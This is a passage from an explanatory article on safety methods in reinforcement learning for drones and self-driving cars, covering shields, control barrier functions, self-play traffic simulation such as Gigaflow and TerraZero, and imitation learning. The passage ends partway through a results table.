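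The drone test shows why that search can be a problem. A small Crazyflie drone had to reach a hover target that changed every five seconds, while some obstacles moved at random and others flew towards it. Ordinary PPO received penalties for entering an obstacle's safety margin, for being on course to enter it within half a second, and for colliding, but it still gave up safety for reward. When Mestres and colleagues raised the penalties, training became unstable, though they accept that more careful tuning might have helped. Their own method earned a comparable task reward with a low violation rate throughout training. The trained policies then worked on the real humanoid and drone without further training, and the drone dodged approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

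The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It requires more simulated runs per update than the experiments used, and the required number grows with the number of weights in the network. The guarantee also weakens with every update. Without discounting, setting δ = 0.05 would keep the probability of a violation in an episode below 5%. But the drone's episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the discount factor was 0.99, so a violation in the last second counted for almost nothing. With those settings, the study's formula gives an upper bound on that probability of far more than 100%, which is uninformative. Mestres and colleagues call the bounds loose. The evidence that these policies are safe is therefore experimental.

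### Shields

A safety filter checks individual actions instead of changing the training objective. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such filter, the shield. The designer writes the safety rules in formal logic and supplies a coarse model of how the surroundings can behave. An algorithm then treats the task as a game against the surroundings and finds every state from which the machine can stay safe whatever they do. The shield blocks any action that might lead out of this set.

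Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The shield won't let the policy open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The tank is still safe at 94 litres, but three seconds at full inflow would fill it. Similarly, a car heading for a cliff has to start braking long before it reaches the edge.

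The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the policy's chosen action when that action is unsafe. With replacement, the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because it never experiences their consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that this kind of shield has to stay on after training.

The proof holds for any policy, however badly trained, so nobody has to analyse the network. But it doesn't hold if the model of the surroundings is wrong. If the valve can let in 3 litres a second, more than the model assumes, the tank may overflow even though the shield works as designed. Even this small problem produced a game with 602 states. A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so listing the states quickly becomes impractical.

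### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the list with a formula. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive wherever the state is safe. The controller must then satisfy the following condition at every moment, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant:

ḣ ≥ −αh

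α can also be a more general increasing function. The smaller the safety margin h is, the more slowly it may shrink, and at h = 0 it must not shrink at all. A machine that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition stays safe.

For a car that follows another, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the gap, v the speed of the rear car and τ the minimum time gap. If the gap is 24 metres, τ is 1 second, and the rear car drives at 20 m/s and the front car at 15 m/s, then h = 4. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so ḣ = −5 − a, where a is the rear car's acceleration. With α = 1, the condition ḣ ≥ −αh becomes −5 − a ≥ −4, so the rear car must brake at 1 m/s² or more. If the policy already brakes that hard, the filter leaves its action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

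Obstacle avoidance for drones is harder because h usually depends only on position. A drone's acceleration doesn't change its position at once. It changes the speed first, so the filter has to look at the second derivative too. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, use this function:

B = |r|² − r_safe²

Let r be the vector from the obstacle to the drone, v the drone's velocity and a its acceleration, and let the obstacle stand still. (Zhang and colleagues describe r as pointing the other way, but their formulas only work in this direction.) Then:

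- Ḃ = 2r·v, which is negative when the drone approaches
- B̈ = 2|v|² + 2r·a, the first expression that contains the acceleration

Now apply the barrier condition twice. Define ψ = Ḃ + pB and require ψ̇ ≥ −qψ. If ψ and B both start at or above zero, ψ stays there, and therefore so does B. Writing this out gives:

B̈ + (p + q)Ḃ + pqB ≥ 0

### A drone that cannot brake hard enough

Suppose a drone is 3 metres from a tree and flying straight at it at 5 m/s. The safety radius is 0.5 metres, and p = q = 4, so the coefficients are 8 and 16. Along the line from the tree to the drone, r = 3 and v = −5, and a positive value of a means braking.

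- B = 3² − 0.5² = 8.75
- Ḃ = 2 × 3 × (−5) = −30
- B̈ = 2 × 5² + 2 × 3 × a = 50 + 6a

The condition is 50 + 6a − 240 + 140 ≥ 0, so a must be at least 8.3 m/s². A drone that keeps its height and may tilt by no more than 30 degrees can accelerate horizontally at 9.81 × tan 30°, or about 5.7 m/s², at most, so the filter has no valid answer. Swerving doesn't help, because an acceleration at right angles to r adds nothing to r·a.

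Yet the drone could stop in time by braking at a constant 5 m/s², which would bring it to rest after 2.5 metres, exactly at the safety radius. The barrier condition is stricter than the laws of motion because it requires most of the braking to happen early. The proof's starting conditions don't reveal the problem either, since B is positive and ψ = −30 + 4 × 8.75 = 5.

Larger coefficients only postpone the difficulty. With 12 and 36, the filter would let the drone fly on until it was about 2.95 metres from the tree, and 0.2 seconds later the drone would need to brake at about 6.8 m/s². Seeing the tree sooner helps much more. With the original coefficients and a steady 5 m/s, the filter starts to brake at 4.3 metres and never needs more than about 4.5 m/s². The difficulty arises if the tree first becomes visible at 3 metres.

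A safety filter still has to send the motors a command when no acceleration satisfies all its conditions. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, tested this in simulation with an ordinary path-following controller. In such cases, the drone carried out the controller's original command, reduced to the acceleration limit. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², this happened at 352 recorded time steps, and the drone flew through an obstacle. With 0.75 m/s², there was always an acceleration that met the conditions, and the drone stayed outside the safety boundary by only about a millimetre. Rahmadiansah states that the safety proof does not cover the fallback.

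Ames and colleagues describe a way to build the vehicle's limits into the barrier function. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h as the smallest margin the machine would have if it started that manoeuvre now. In the example, full braking at 5.7 m/s² stops the drone about 0.8 metres from the tree, so h is about 0.3 and the state counts as safe. As long as h is not negative, the manoeuvre itself is always a valid answer. However, the filter usually has to simulate the manoeuvre and work out how h changes with every part of the state, which takes a lot of computation for complicated machines.

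### The Zhejiang University drone

Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University used the barrier idea both in the reward during training and in a filter during flight. Their policy receives a small depth image from the drone's camera, the drone's velocity and attitude, the policy's previous action and the direction of the goal. It outputs a thrust and the angles at which the drone should fly 100 times a second. They trained it with PPO on 1,000 simulated drones at once.

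The reward has a progress term based on the shortest free path to the goal, which Dijkstra's route-finding algorithm computes from a map. This avoids rewarding a drone for flying into a dead end near the goal. The safety term uses b, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. It subtracts up to 2 points when ḃ + γb is negative, where ḃ is the rate of change of b and γ is a barrier coefficient, not the discount factor. The penalty therefore depends on speed as well as distance. If γ is 2 and the drone is 1 metre outside the margin, it can approach the obstacle at 2 m/s without penalty but loses 1 point at 3 m/s. Only the reward uses the map, so the policy can fly without it.

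In flight, the filter finds the nearest obstacle point in the depth data and changes the policy's chosen acceleration only as much as needed to satisfy the condition derived above. This took about 0.09 milliseconds on average and never more than 0.39.

To find out what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues flew four versions through eight unfamiliar simulated courses, 50 times each. These are the percentages of flights that reached the goal:

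| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for straight-line progress | 51.75 | 35.00 | 21.25 | 0 |
| Reward for progress along the shortest path | 62.25 | 67.75 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| The same, with the barrier term in the reward | 84.50 | 94.00 | 52.25 | 37.25 |
| The same, with the filter in flight | 88.75 | 100 | 75.00 | 47.50 |

The barrier term in the reward helped a great deal at 3 and 5 m/s but lowered the success rate slightly at 7 and 9 m/s. Zhang and colleagues suggest that at high speed, small changes in control alter the margin too sharply for the policy to learn it from reward alone. The filter helped at every speed, most of all at 7 m/s. It intervened in about 13% of control steps in complex simulated tests.

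They also compared the barrier term with the more obvious method of doubling the safety margin to 0.4 metres and penalising any entry into it. At 5 m/s, the barrier version succeeded in 92.5% of flights and the wider-margin version in about 87%. With 160 trials, that difference could be partly due to chance.

At 9 m/s, more than half the flights failed, although the filter was meant to guarantee safety. Some of these drones may have got stuck instead of crashing, which Zhang and colleagues think explains most of the failures at 3 m/s. But the worked example suggests that being unable to brake hard enough is also a likely cause at high speed. A drone that can brake at 5.7 m/s² needs about 7 metres to stop from 9 m/s, and the obstacles on these courses were close together.

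A comparison with four other systems used 16 unfamiliar courses and 160 flights per speed. Ego-Planner builds a map and keeps replanning a path through it. The others are learned. NavRL uses PPO, YOPO chooses among a fixed set of short manoeuvres, and DiffPhys learns by passing gradients through a physics simulation. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

| Target speed | Zhang and colleagues | DiffPhys | YOPO | NavRL | Ego-Planner |
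| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m/s | 96.9 | 70.6 | 26.9 | 43.1 | 70.6 |
| 5 m/s | 96.3 | 55.6 | 21.3 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 7 m/s | 73.8 | 57.5 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 9 m/s | 56.9 | 51.3 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

At the 9 m/s setting, the new system led DiffPhys by only nine flights out of 160. However, DiffPhys flew at only about 3 m/s whatever the target speed, while the new system averaged 7.58 m/s in its successful flights at that setting. The comparison may somewhat overstate the new system's advantage, because the other systems were built for different surroundings. Zhang and colleagues make this point about NavRL, which was trained in more regular scenes.

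The real drone flew a 15-metre indoor course in four layouts with increasing clutter, ten times per layout at each of three target speeds. It succeeded every time in the two easier layouts. At 5 m/s it failed once in the hardest layout, and at 7 m/s it failed once in one of the two harder layouts and twice in the other. In a forest, a version trained with fewer obstacles and a higher speed limit averaged 7 m/s over more than 35 metres and reached 7.5 m/s.

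Zhang and colleagues trained the drone with only stationary obstacles but also tested it against moving ones. It succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles, and the failures mostly involved obstacles that approached from outside the camera's view. It also succeeded in all ten real flights against a single obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s, but this is weak evidence because a drone that fails 20% of the time would still pass ten in a row about one time in nine.

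### What the proofs take for granted

A filter can only prevent collisions with obstacles the drone has detected. The formula in the Zhejiang study also treats every obstacle as stationary, because it includes the drone's velocity but not the obstacle's. In the worked example, the filter requires no braking 4.3 metres from an obstacle if the drone flies at 5 m/s. If the obstacle is another drone approaching at 2 m/s, the closing speed is 7 m/s and the same condition would require about 10.5 m/s² of braking. Measuring the obstacle's velocity would correct this, but such measurements are uncertain.

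Small errors are less serious. Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or an inaccurate model pushes the machine out of the safe set, a controller that satisfies the condition drives it back. This is useful if the boundary lies some distance outside the obstacle, which is a good reason to set a generous safety radius.

The vehicle model is another weak point. The calculations above assume that a drone can accelerate in any direction immediately, but it has to tilt first. In the example, full braking leaves 0.3 metres to spare, which the drone covers in 0.06 seconds at 5 m/s. If tilting takes longer than that, the drone enters the safety radius. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, argue that such a filter guarantees safety only for a simplified model of the drone. They differentiate B four times instead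 of twice, so that the motors' turning forces appear in the formula and the filter accounts for tilting.

Their simulated drone, which followed a path using MPC, had no collisions in 300 random courses with 12, 20 or 28 obstacles. They also made three real flights among nine cylinders without a collision. But the filter was given the exact position of every obstacle, and in the real flights a motion-capture system tracked the drone 240 times a second. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, used a real camera and a simplified vehicle.

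Several obstacles can also require accelerations in conflicting directions, so that no single acceleration satisfies every condition, even if each condition can be satisfied alone. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter that can handle hundreds of obstacles with little computation.

Finally, a filter can keep a drone safe without getting it to its goal. In 39 of the 300 simulated flights by Liu and colleagues, the drone stopped at the edge of an obstacle's safety zone and stayed there. As in the head-on example, the path-following controller keeps pushing the drone towards the obstacle, the filter cancels the push, and neither moves it sideways. A hovering drone can wait there until its battery runs low, but a car that stops permanently in a traffic lane creates a new hazard.

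## How does a policy get enough dangerous experience without causing real crashes?

A policy learns from a collision penalty only if it sometimes comes close to a collision. Crashes in a simulator are harmless, but if the simulated drivers are careful and predictable, the policy learns little more about avoiding collisions than it would on a real road.

### Why ordinary traffic teaches little

Cornelisse and colleagues worked with 160,147 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public driving data, about 400 hours in total. At an average of 40 km/h, the recording car would cover 16,000 km in that time. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that human drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States as a whole, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. On either estimate, we should expect less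 than one crash by the recording car in the dataset. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds that most recorded miles consist of lane following, gentle curves and routine stops, and that collecting more recordings fills gaps in the data only slowly.

Simulated driving has the same problem once the policy is competent. On an empty road, the value function's prediction is nearly always right, so the advantages that PPO learns from are close to zero and the network barely changes. As the policy improves, it spends more of its training time in situations like this.

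### Replayed, scripted and learned traffic

In log replay, the policy controls one car while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The traffic is realistic as long as the policy drives much as the recorded human driver did. Suppose the human stopped at a crossing and the car behind stopped 5 metres short of the human's car. If the policy stops 15 metres earlier, the replayed car drives into it. The policy is then penalised for braking early, which is the opposite of what a defensive driver should learn. The designer can ignore collisions from behind, but then the policy learns nothing about the traffic behind it. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) instead turns recordings into simulations where other traffic can react.

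Scripted traffic reacts by fixed rules. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle in front:

acceleration = a(1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²)

Here a is the highest acceleration, v₀ the speed the driver wants and s* the safety margin. With a = 1.5 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s and s* = 15 metres, a car at 10 m/s accelerates at 1.1 m/s² when the gap is 60 metres and brakes at 2.2 m/s² when it is 10 metres. The formula has no steering term, so a car that follows it stays on its given path and never swerves, drifts or cuts in. Designers can script these hazards, but then the policy practises only the ones they thought of.

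In self-play, the policy also controls the other road users. Wu and colleagues find this attractive because the traffic improves along with the policy, so the interactions get harder without anyone designing them. Slow simulation was the main obstacle at first. According to Emerge Lab's *pufferdrive 2.0*, an early simulator called Nocturne ran about 2,000 steps a second, and its cars reached around 80% of their goals after several days of training. Cornelisse and colleagues used a faster simulator and started their self-play from recorded positions. After two billion steps, which took a day on one graphics processor, an average of 0.44% of the cars in an unseen scene collided. They estimate that this still amounts to a crash roughly every 10 km.

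### How Gigaflow works

Gigaflow, the Apple system that the Tartu group tried to follow, used about 500 times as many steps. It is an object-level simulator, which represents road users as moving boxes and the road as polygons, with no camera images. Gigaflow trains on about 1.2 million steps per second, while Wu and colleagues put the speed of image-rendering simulators at tens of frames per second.

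Cusumano-Towner and colleagues started from eight CARLA maps with 136 km of lanes and stretched, sheared and mirrored them into 128 versions. They ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with between 1 and 150 road users driving from random starting points to random destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, each road user picked one of twelve changes to its forward and sideways acceleration. Hazards arose without scripted near misses because many road users with different destinations shared the same few streets.

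One small network controls all of them. It receives the size and handling of the vehicle it is driving, and the boxes range from 0.8 metres long, about the footprint of a pedestrian, to 7 metres. This is fast because the computer can work out everyone's next action in one batch, and everyone's experience improves the same network. The drawback is that the pedestrians move like very small cars and can't, for example, step sideways.

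If every road user had the same aims, though, the policy would learn to rely on its copies to drive courteously. Each road user therefore draws its own reward weights, as in Tartu, and can't see the others'. A car approaching a red light may have only a small penalty for running it, so the policy can't tell whether the car will stop until it acts. The collision penalty is a weight between 0 and 3 plus 0.1 points per m/s, so a car loses between 1 and 4 points for a crash at 10 m/s, compared with the 1 point it gains for reaching a goal. Even the most reckless Gigaflow car therefore loses something by crashing, unlike a Tartu car with a weight near zero.

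Up to 5% of simulated drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. These drivers get no advance signal of either failure, so their earlier behaviour doesn't reveal that one is coming. The training algorithm excludes their recordings and learns only from those of the road users who have to respond to them.

Discounting can make running a red light more rewarding than waiting for it to change. Gigaflow uses γ = 0.999 with steps of 0.3 seconds, so an event 20 seconds ahead keeps 94% of its weight, far more than in most of the studies that Knox and colleagues surveyed. Even so, if a car's expected reward for the rest of its drive is 20 points, waiting 60 seconds at a red light reduces it by about 3.6 points, while the penalty for running the light is at most 1. Waiting 10 seconds reduces it by about 0.7. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore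 kept every red light in training to 10 seconds or less, so that cars with a high penalty weight for red lights would never gain by running them. They found that the trained policy also waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

### Advantage filtering

Self-play among unpredictable drivers produces dangerous moments, but they are a small part of the data. Gigaflow deals with this by advantage filtering. After each round of simulation, the algorithm estimates the advantage of every recorded action and adds the largest absolute value to a running average. It then discards every action whose absolute advantage is below 1% of that average.

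Suppose the average is 3, so the threshold is 0.03. The car in the first section that failed to brake had an advantage of −1.02, so the filter keeps its data in the batch. If a car on a clear road does 0.01 better than predicted, the filter drops its data. Over a whole run the filter discards about 80% of the data, and in the early rounds more than 90%.

The filter raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second, because the computer no longer calculates updates that would change almost nothing. It also produced a better policy, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had not expected. In a comparison with about 30% of the full computing budget, the version without the filter levelled off at a much lower score on one of the CARLA tests and ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals. One plausible reason for the improvement is that thousands of uneventful samples no longer dilute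 the few that matter.

The filter selects surprising situations, whether or not they are dangerous, so it also keeps an unexpectedly clear junction. It can't provide situations that never occurred in the simulation.

### What a billion kilometres bought

A full Gigaflow run covers a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km and 9,500 years of driving. It takes just under ten days on eight A100 graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 for the run. Human drivers would have about 1,900 police-reported crashes over that distance at the US rate.

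Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. Cars in the leftmost lane merged reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km. Another test, in which three streams of traffic merge without lights, took the full trillion steps.

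As crashes became rare, simulator faults began to account for most of the rest. Some cars were recorded as leaving the road because they had crossed a gap of less than a millimetre between two lanes in the map file. The team watched recordings of the incidents, fixed the faults and retrained the policy, and repeated this many times. Anyone who trains a policy to a very low crash rate will probably have to do the same, because a fault that affects one drive in a million doesn't matter until the policy itself fails about that rarely.

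### Results on the benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested a single policy on three benchmarks, without further training on any of them.

| Benchmark | Test drives | Other traffic | Gigaflow's score | Best earlier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, mean of three route sets | Routes of 1–3 km with staged hazards | Rule-based cars, pedestrians who run into the road | 94.7 | 88.3 |
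| nuPlan, val14 set | 1,118 short scenes from recordings in four cities | Cars that follow the lane centre by the Intelligent Driver Model, replayed pedestrians | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 44,097 eight-second scenes from Waymo recordings | Cars that follow recorded paths at speeds set by the same model | 99.2 | 94.3 |

All three scores have a maximum of 100, but they measure different things. The nuPlan score combines collisions with progress, comfort, speed limits and other terms. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues created one by multiplying the distance driven relative to the human driver, capped at 1, by the share of scenes in which the vehicle neither collided nor left the road.

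The collisions are more informative than the scores. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The team examined each one and attributed nine to sensor noise or faulty starting positions, such as another road user appearing inside the car. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while the car was stopped or taking evasive action. In the other two, another vehicle ran a red light.

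In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The team judged about 104 of these collisions unavoidable because a scripted car caused them, for example by swerving straight into the policy's car. Another 78 scenes began with the policy's car already touching something, usually a pedestrian. The remaining five collisions were avoidable and the policy's fault, though other factors also contributed. In one of them, the policy was evading a car approaching fast from behind.

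The developers are judging their own system here, but they published videos of every case, so others can check. Most of their explanations look fair. The two red-light cases in nuPlan are harder to dismiss, because defensive driving means allowing for other people's mistakes. The same applies to CARLA, where 20% of the recorded infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted out from the pavement. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that a policy could prevent these only by adapting to that particular test. That may be true of a scripted pedestrian who takes no notice of the car, but a careful human driver slows down beside people who might step out.

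These benchmarks are also poor evidence that the policy drives more safely than people. The recorded human drivers "collided" in 0.61% of the Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for the policy, but they can hardly have had real crashes at anything like that rate. Most of these events presumably come from errors in the measured positions. According to Wu and colleagues, replaying the human's own drive in nuPlan earns only 82 points, with a score of 86 for avoiding at-fault collisions, probably because the scripted cars don't make room for the human as the real ones did.

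### Three million kilometres between incidents

Gigaflow's cars drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years without a break, before one of them hit something or left the road. That is about 3.6 times the distance between police-reported crashes in the United States and 120 times the distance between crashes in San Francisco.

However, the conditions were much easier than in training. Copies of the policy drove all the cars, each with the highest collision weight. Each world had 50 cars instead of up to 150. The team removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, replaced the randomised traffic lights with CARLA's standard ones, and ran the policy 15 times a second instead of about three. Each car also perceived the others as 10 cm larger on every side, which added a safety margin. The size range left out pedestrians and long lorries.

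The figure shows how rarely these cars crash into each other when they all drive by the same cautious rules. Human drivers share the road with drunk, tired and distracted people, and most recorded crashes probably involve at least one careless driver. They also face rain, glare and worn tyres, which the simulator doesn't have. The comparison is unfair to Gigaflow in one respect, because its count includes every touch, while people never report many minor collisions to the police. But this doesn't make up for the absence of bad drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the human rates only for reference and present the result as a demonstration of stable traffic simulation, which seems right.

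The Waymax collisions suggest roughly how much the crash rate depends on the other drivers. Each scene is less than 100 metres long by the team's description, so all 44,097 together cover less than about 4,400 km. Five avoidable collisions in that distance make at least one every 880 km or so, thousands of times the rate among cautious copies of the policy. This comparison isn't fair either, since the Waymax data are noisy and include many difficult interactions. Still, a self-play figure seems unlikely to predict the crash rate among drivers that aren't copies of the policy.

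### TerraZero and OpenGigaflow

TerraZero, which the simulation company Applied Intuition published in July 2026, keeps most of the Gigaflow method and adds scripted hazards. Wu and colleagues object that Gigaflow includes rare cases only by chance. Gigaflow's worlds contain moving road users and stationary boxes, but no roadworks, crash scenes or jaywalkers. TerraZero adds rows of cones with workers beside them, several arrangements of crashed cars, parked buses, groups of people on crossings, and jaywalkers. Some cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model with cautious, normal or assertive settings, and others use a rule-based planner that compares several possible paths.

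The scripted road users also keep the learned policy from settling into habits that work only among its copies, because it doesn't control them. The Tartu cars had such habits and ended up nose to nose with oncoming traffic in CARLA. TerraZero also replaces the hard cut-off of advantage filtering with random sampling, so the algorithm trains more often on stretches of driving with larger advantages.

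Wu and colleagues trained the policy on 16 A100 processors and tested it on val14 and InterPlan. InterPlan modifies nuPlan scenes to include situations such as roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and overtaking with oncoming traffic.

| Measure (maximum 100) | TerraZero | Gigaflow | Best rule-based planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| val14, overall | 94.2 | 93.8 | 92.3 |
| val14, no at-fault collisions | 99.0 | 98.4 | 97.9 (a different planner) |
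| val14, progress | 92.9 | 93.6 | 90.3 (a different planner) |
| InterPlan, 80 scenes | 70.9 | no score | 63.7 |

TerraZero's lead over Gigaflow on val14 is slim, and the comparison favours TerraZero because it trained on nuPlan's maps and Gigaflow did not. The InterPlan result is more interesting because an ordinary PPO policy scores only 42 on that benchmark. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, TerraZero scored 71.3 overall, with 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route. It seems to handle unusual situations mostly by slowing down or stopping, which is a reasonable failure mode.

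Wu and colleagues credit the scripted hazards for this result and acknowledge that the InterPlan scenes resemble what the policy practised. The result is good evidence that practising with roadworks and jaywalkers helps a policy handle those hazards, but weaker evidence that it helps with hazards nobody scripted. Gigaflow has no InterPlan score, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from the scripted hazards rather than the other changes.

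Their own data give less support to another of their criticisms, that Gigaflow's synthetic maps are too uniform. They trained separate policies on different map sources, including CARLA's five artificial towns, and tested each policy on scenes from the other sources. Scores depended on the test maps and hardly at all on the training maps. The training runs were shorter and each comparison used about 100 scenes, so they could have missed small differences.

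TerraZero simulates 2.8 million steps a second on eight server processors. Gigaflow reaches 1.2 million with advantage filtering, so TerraZero is a little over twice as fast. Wu and colleagues list Gigaflow at 530,000, its rate without the filter, which makes the difference look fivefold.

Neither Apple nor Applied Intuition released a version that outsiders could train, and the Tartu results show how hard it is to rebuild such a system from a description. In December 2026, *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, presented an open version from the car-parts maker Valeo, the research group KE:SAI and New York University. It trains only on CARLA maps and needs one graphics processor for the recipe that took Apple eight. On eight newer processors it reaches 10.5 million steps a second, and at that rate a trillion steps would take about 26 hours. Charraut and colleagues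 write that their agents match Gigaflow, TerraZero and DriveZero on the benchmarks, but they also make the slightly weaker claim that the agents are near the state of the art. If the results hold up, the release matters more for checking how the method works than for its speed, because a university group can now remove the erratic drivers or the hidden driving styles and measure the effect on collisions.

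### Searching for danger

In self-play, dangerous situations arise on their own, but researchers can also search for them deliberately. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to make recorded scenes harder for the policy as it currently drives. A fixed list of hard scenes soon loses its value, because a car cutting in may be deadly for a beginner policy but trivial for an experienced one.

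The second network sees the scene and a summary of the policy's internal state. It picks the eight most relevant objects and changes their speed or the moment they appear, and it can also change the starting state of the policy's own car. The simulator then runs the same policy through the original scene and the altered one. At every step it computes a threat score between 0 and 1 from the time to collision, the distance to other objects and to the road edge, and any crash or departure from the road. The score for a whole run is the average over its worst few moments, with extra weight if the threat changes quickly. The second network earns the difference between the two runs:

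reward = threat in the altered scene − threat in the original scene

In one example, changing a cut-in raised the threat by 0.11. In another, changing a car-following scene lowered it by 0.05, so the network learned to avoid such changes. The most threatening scenes are stored, and the policy trains on a growing share of them.

With this reward, a network can score well by creating crashes that nobody could avoid, because the threat score doesn't distinguish between avoidable and unavoidable crashes. For example, it might make a car appear two metres ahead at full speed. The policy learns little from such crashes, or learns to move very slowly everywhere. Hu and colleagues reduce the problem by limiting the size of each change and starting with small ones, but even a small change can turn a close call into an unavoidable crash.

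They trained for about 4 million km, a four-hundredth of Gigaflow's distance, and tested on NAVSIM v2, a benchmark with recorded scenes and a harder set of synthesised ones. On the harder set, the policy scored 96.7 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The study reports lower scores for three comparison policies, but those scores can't be trusted. They are 85.7 for ordinary PPO, 83.2 for PPO with random changes to the scenes, and 91.1 for a version of the method that ignores the policy's state. The improvement would be large if these scores were right, but all 18 numbers for the three policies are identical to those listed in another of the study's tables for three systems by other research teams. Those systems' results come from a public leaderboard, so the error is more likely to be in the comparison policies' figures.

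This leaves two weaker pieces of evidence. In the training curves, the policy reached a given level of collision reward after about half the driving that ordinary PPO needed. It also beat the best leaderboard system in the comparison, which scored 94.5 on the harder set, but that system has to infer positions from sensor data, while Hu and colleagues' policy receives them exactly. Searching for danger may well save a great deal of simulated driving, but this study doesn't establish how much it reduces collisions.

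## What do human demonstrations add, and can a policy do without them?

Self-play produces many near-accidents, but it does not teach the policy how people drive. Recordings of human drivers do, and most camera-based driving networks learn mainly by imitating them. These networks drive naturally in ordinary traffic but tend to fail when a collision is close.

### Why copying fails near an accident

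One reason is that recordings contain few near-accidents and so seldom show how to get out of one.

The other reason is covariate shift, in which the policy's own errors take it into states that differ from those in its training data. Suppose a policy that copies an expert acts ten times a second and makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps. If it always returned to the expert's line on the next step, it would spend an average of 0.1 of the 100 steps in a ten-second drive off that line. If it never returned, because no recording starts from its new position, the average would be about 5 steps. Over a minute, or 600 steps, the averages would be 0.6 and about 150. Real policies fall between these extremes, since many small errors are easy to correct, but there is less room to correct them beside an obstacle.

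KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a related failure, the copycat problem. In most recordings a car's speed changes little within a second, so a network can achieve a low training error by predicting that the speed will stay the same. It then brakes too late when the car in front slows down. KE:SAI therefore withholds the car's speed from its network until the network has learned to interpret the camera images.

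More open-loop training does not reliably make a driving model safer. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on the driving model AutoVLA, in scenarios where the car has to get past a point of conflict. AutoVLA passed safely in 60% of runs at first, 23% after further open-loop training, and 79% after two rounds of closed-loop training. A second model, ReCogDrive, improved with both, from 15% to 43% with open-loop training and to 86% with closed-loop training.

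### Waymo's combined method

*Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020), an early combination of the two methods, used imitation to train a cautious driving policy and an aggressive one, and reinforcement learning to train a third policy to choose between them. People in the user studies preferred the result to the alternatives. But the car could only do what one of the two imitation policies would do, and the near-accident scenarios were designed by hand.

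Lu and colleagues put both aims into a single objective in 2022. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that stores old experience and reuses it. It maximises:

expected return + λ × average of log π(a|s) over the recorded states s and the expert's actions a

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action, and λ sets the weight of imitation. Doubling that probability always adds 0.69λ to the objective. Both terms guide the policy in states that resemble the recordings, but the policy has to rely mostly on the reward in states that nobody recorded.

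Since imitation takes care of normal driving, the reward only has to cover safety. The collision term is:

R = min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance to the nearest vehicle in metres

A gap of 0.4 metres therefore scores −0.6 at every step, and a gap of a metre or more scores zero. A similar term penalises the car for leaving the road or coming within a metre of its edge. The discount factor is only 0.92. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the rate of the recordings, a penalty two seconds ahead keeps about 8% of its weight, so most of the car's caution about more distant risks probably comes from the human data.

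The data cover more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. To find the hard scenes, Lu and colleagues used a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the scene in simulation. The classifier was trained on about 86,000 examples labelled by people. The table shows results after training on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

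| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human, all scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
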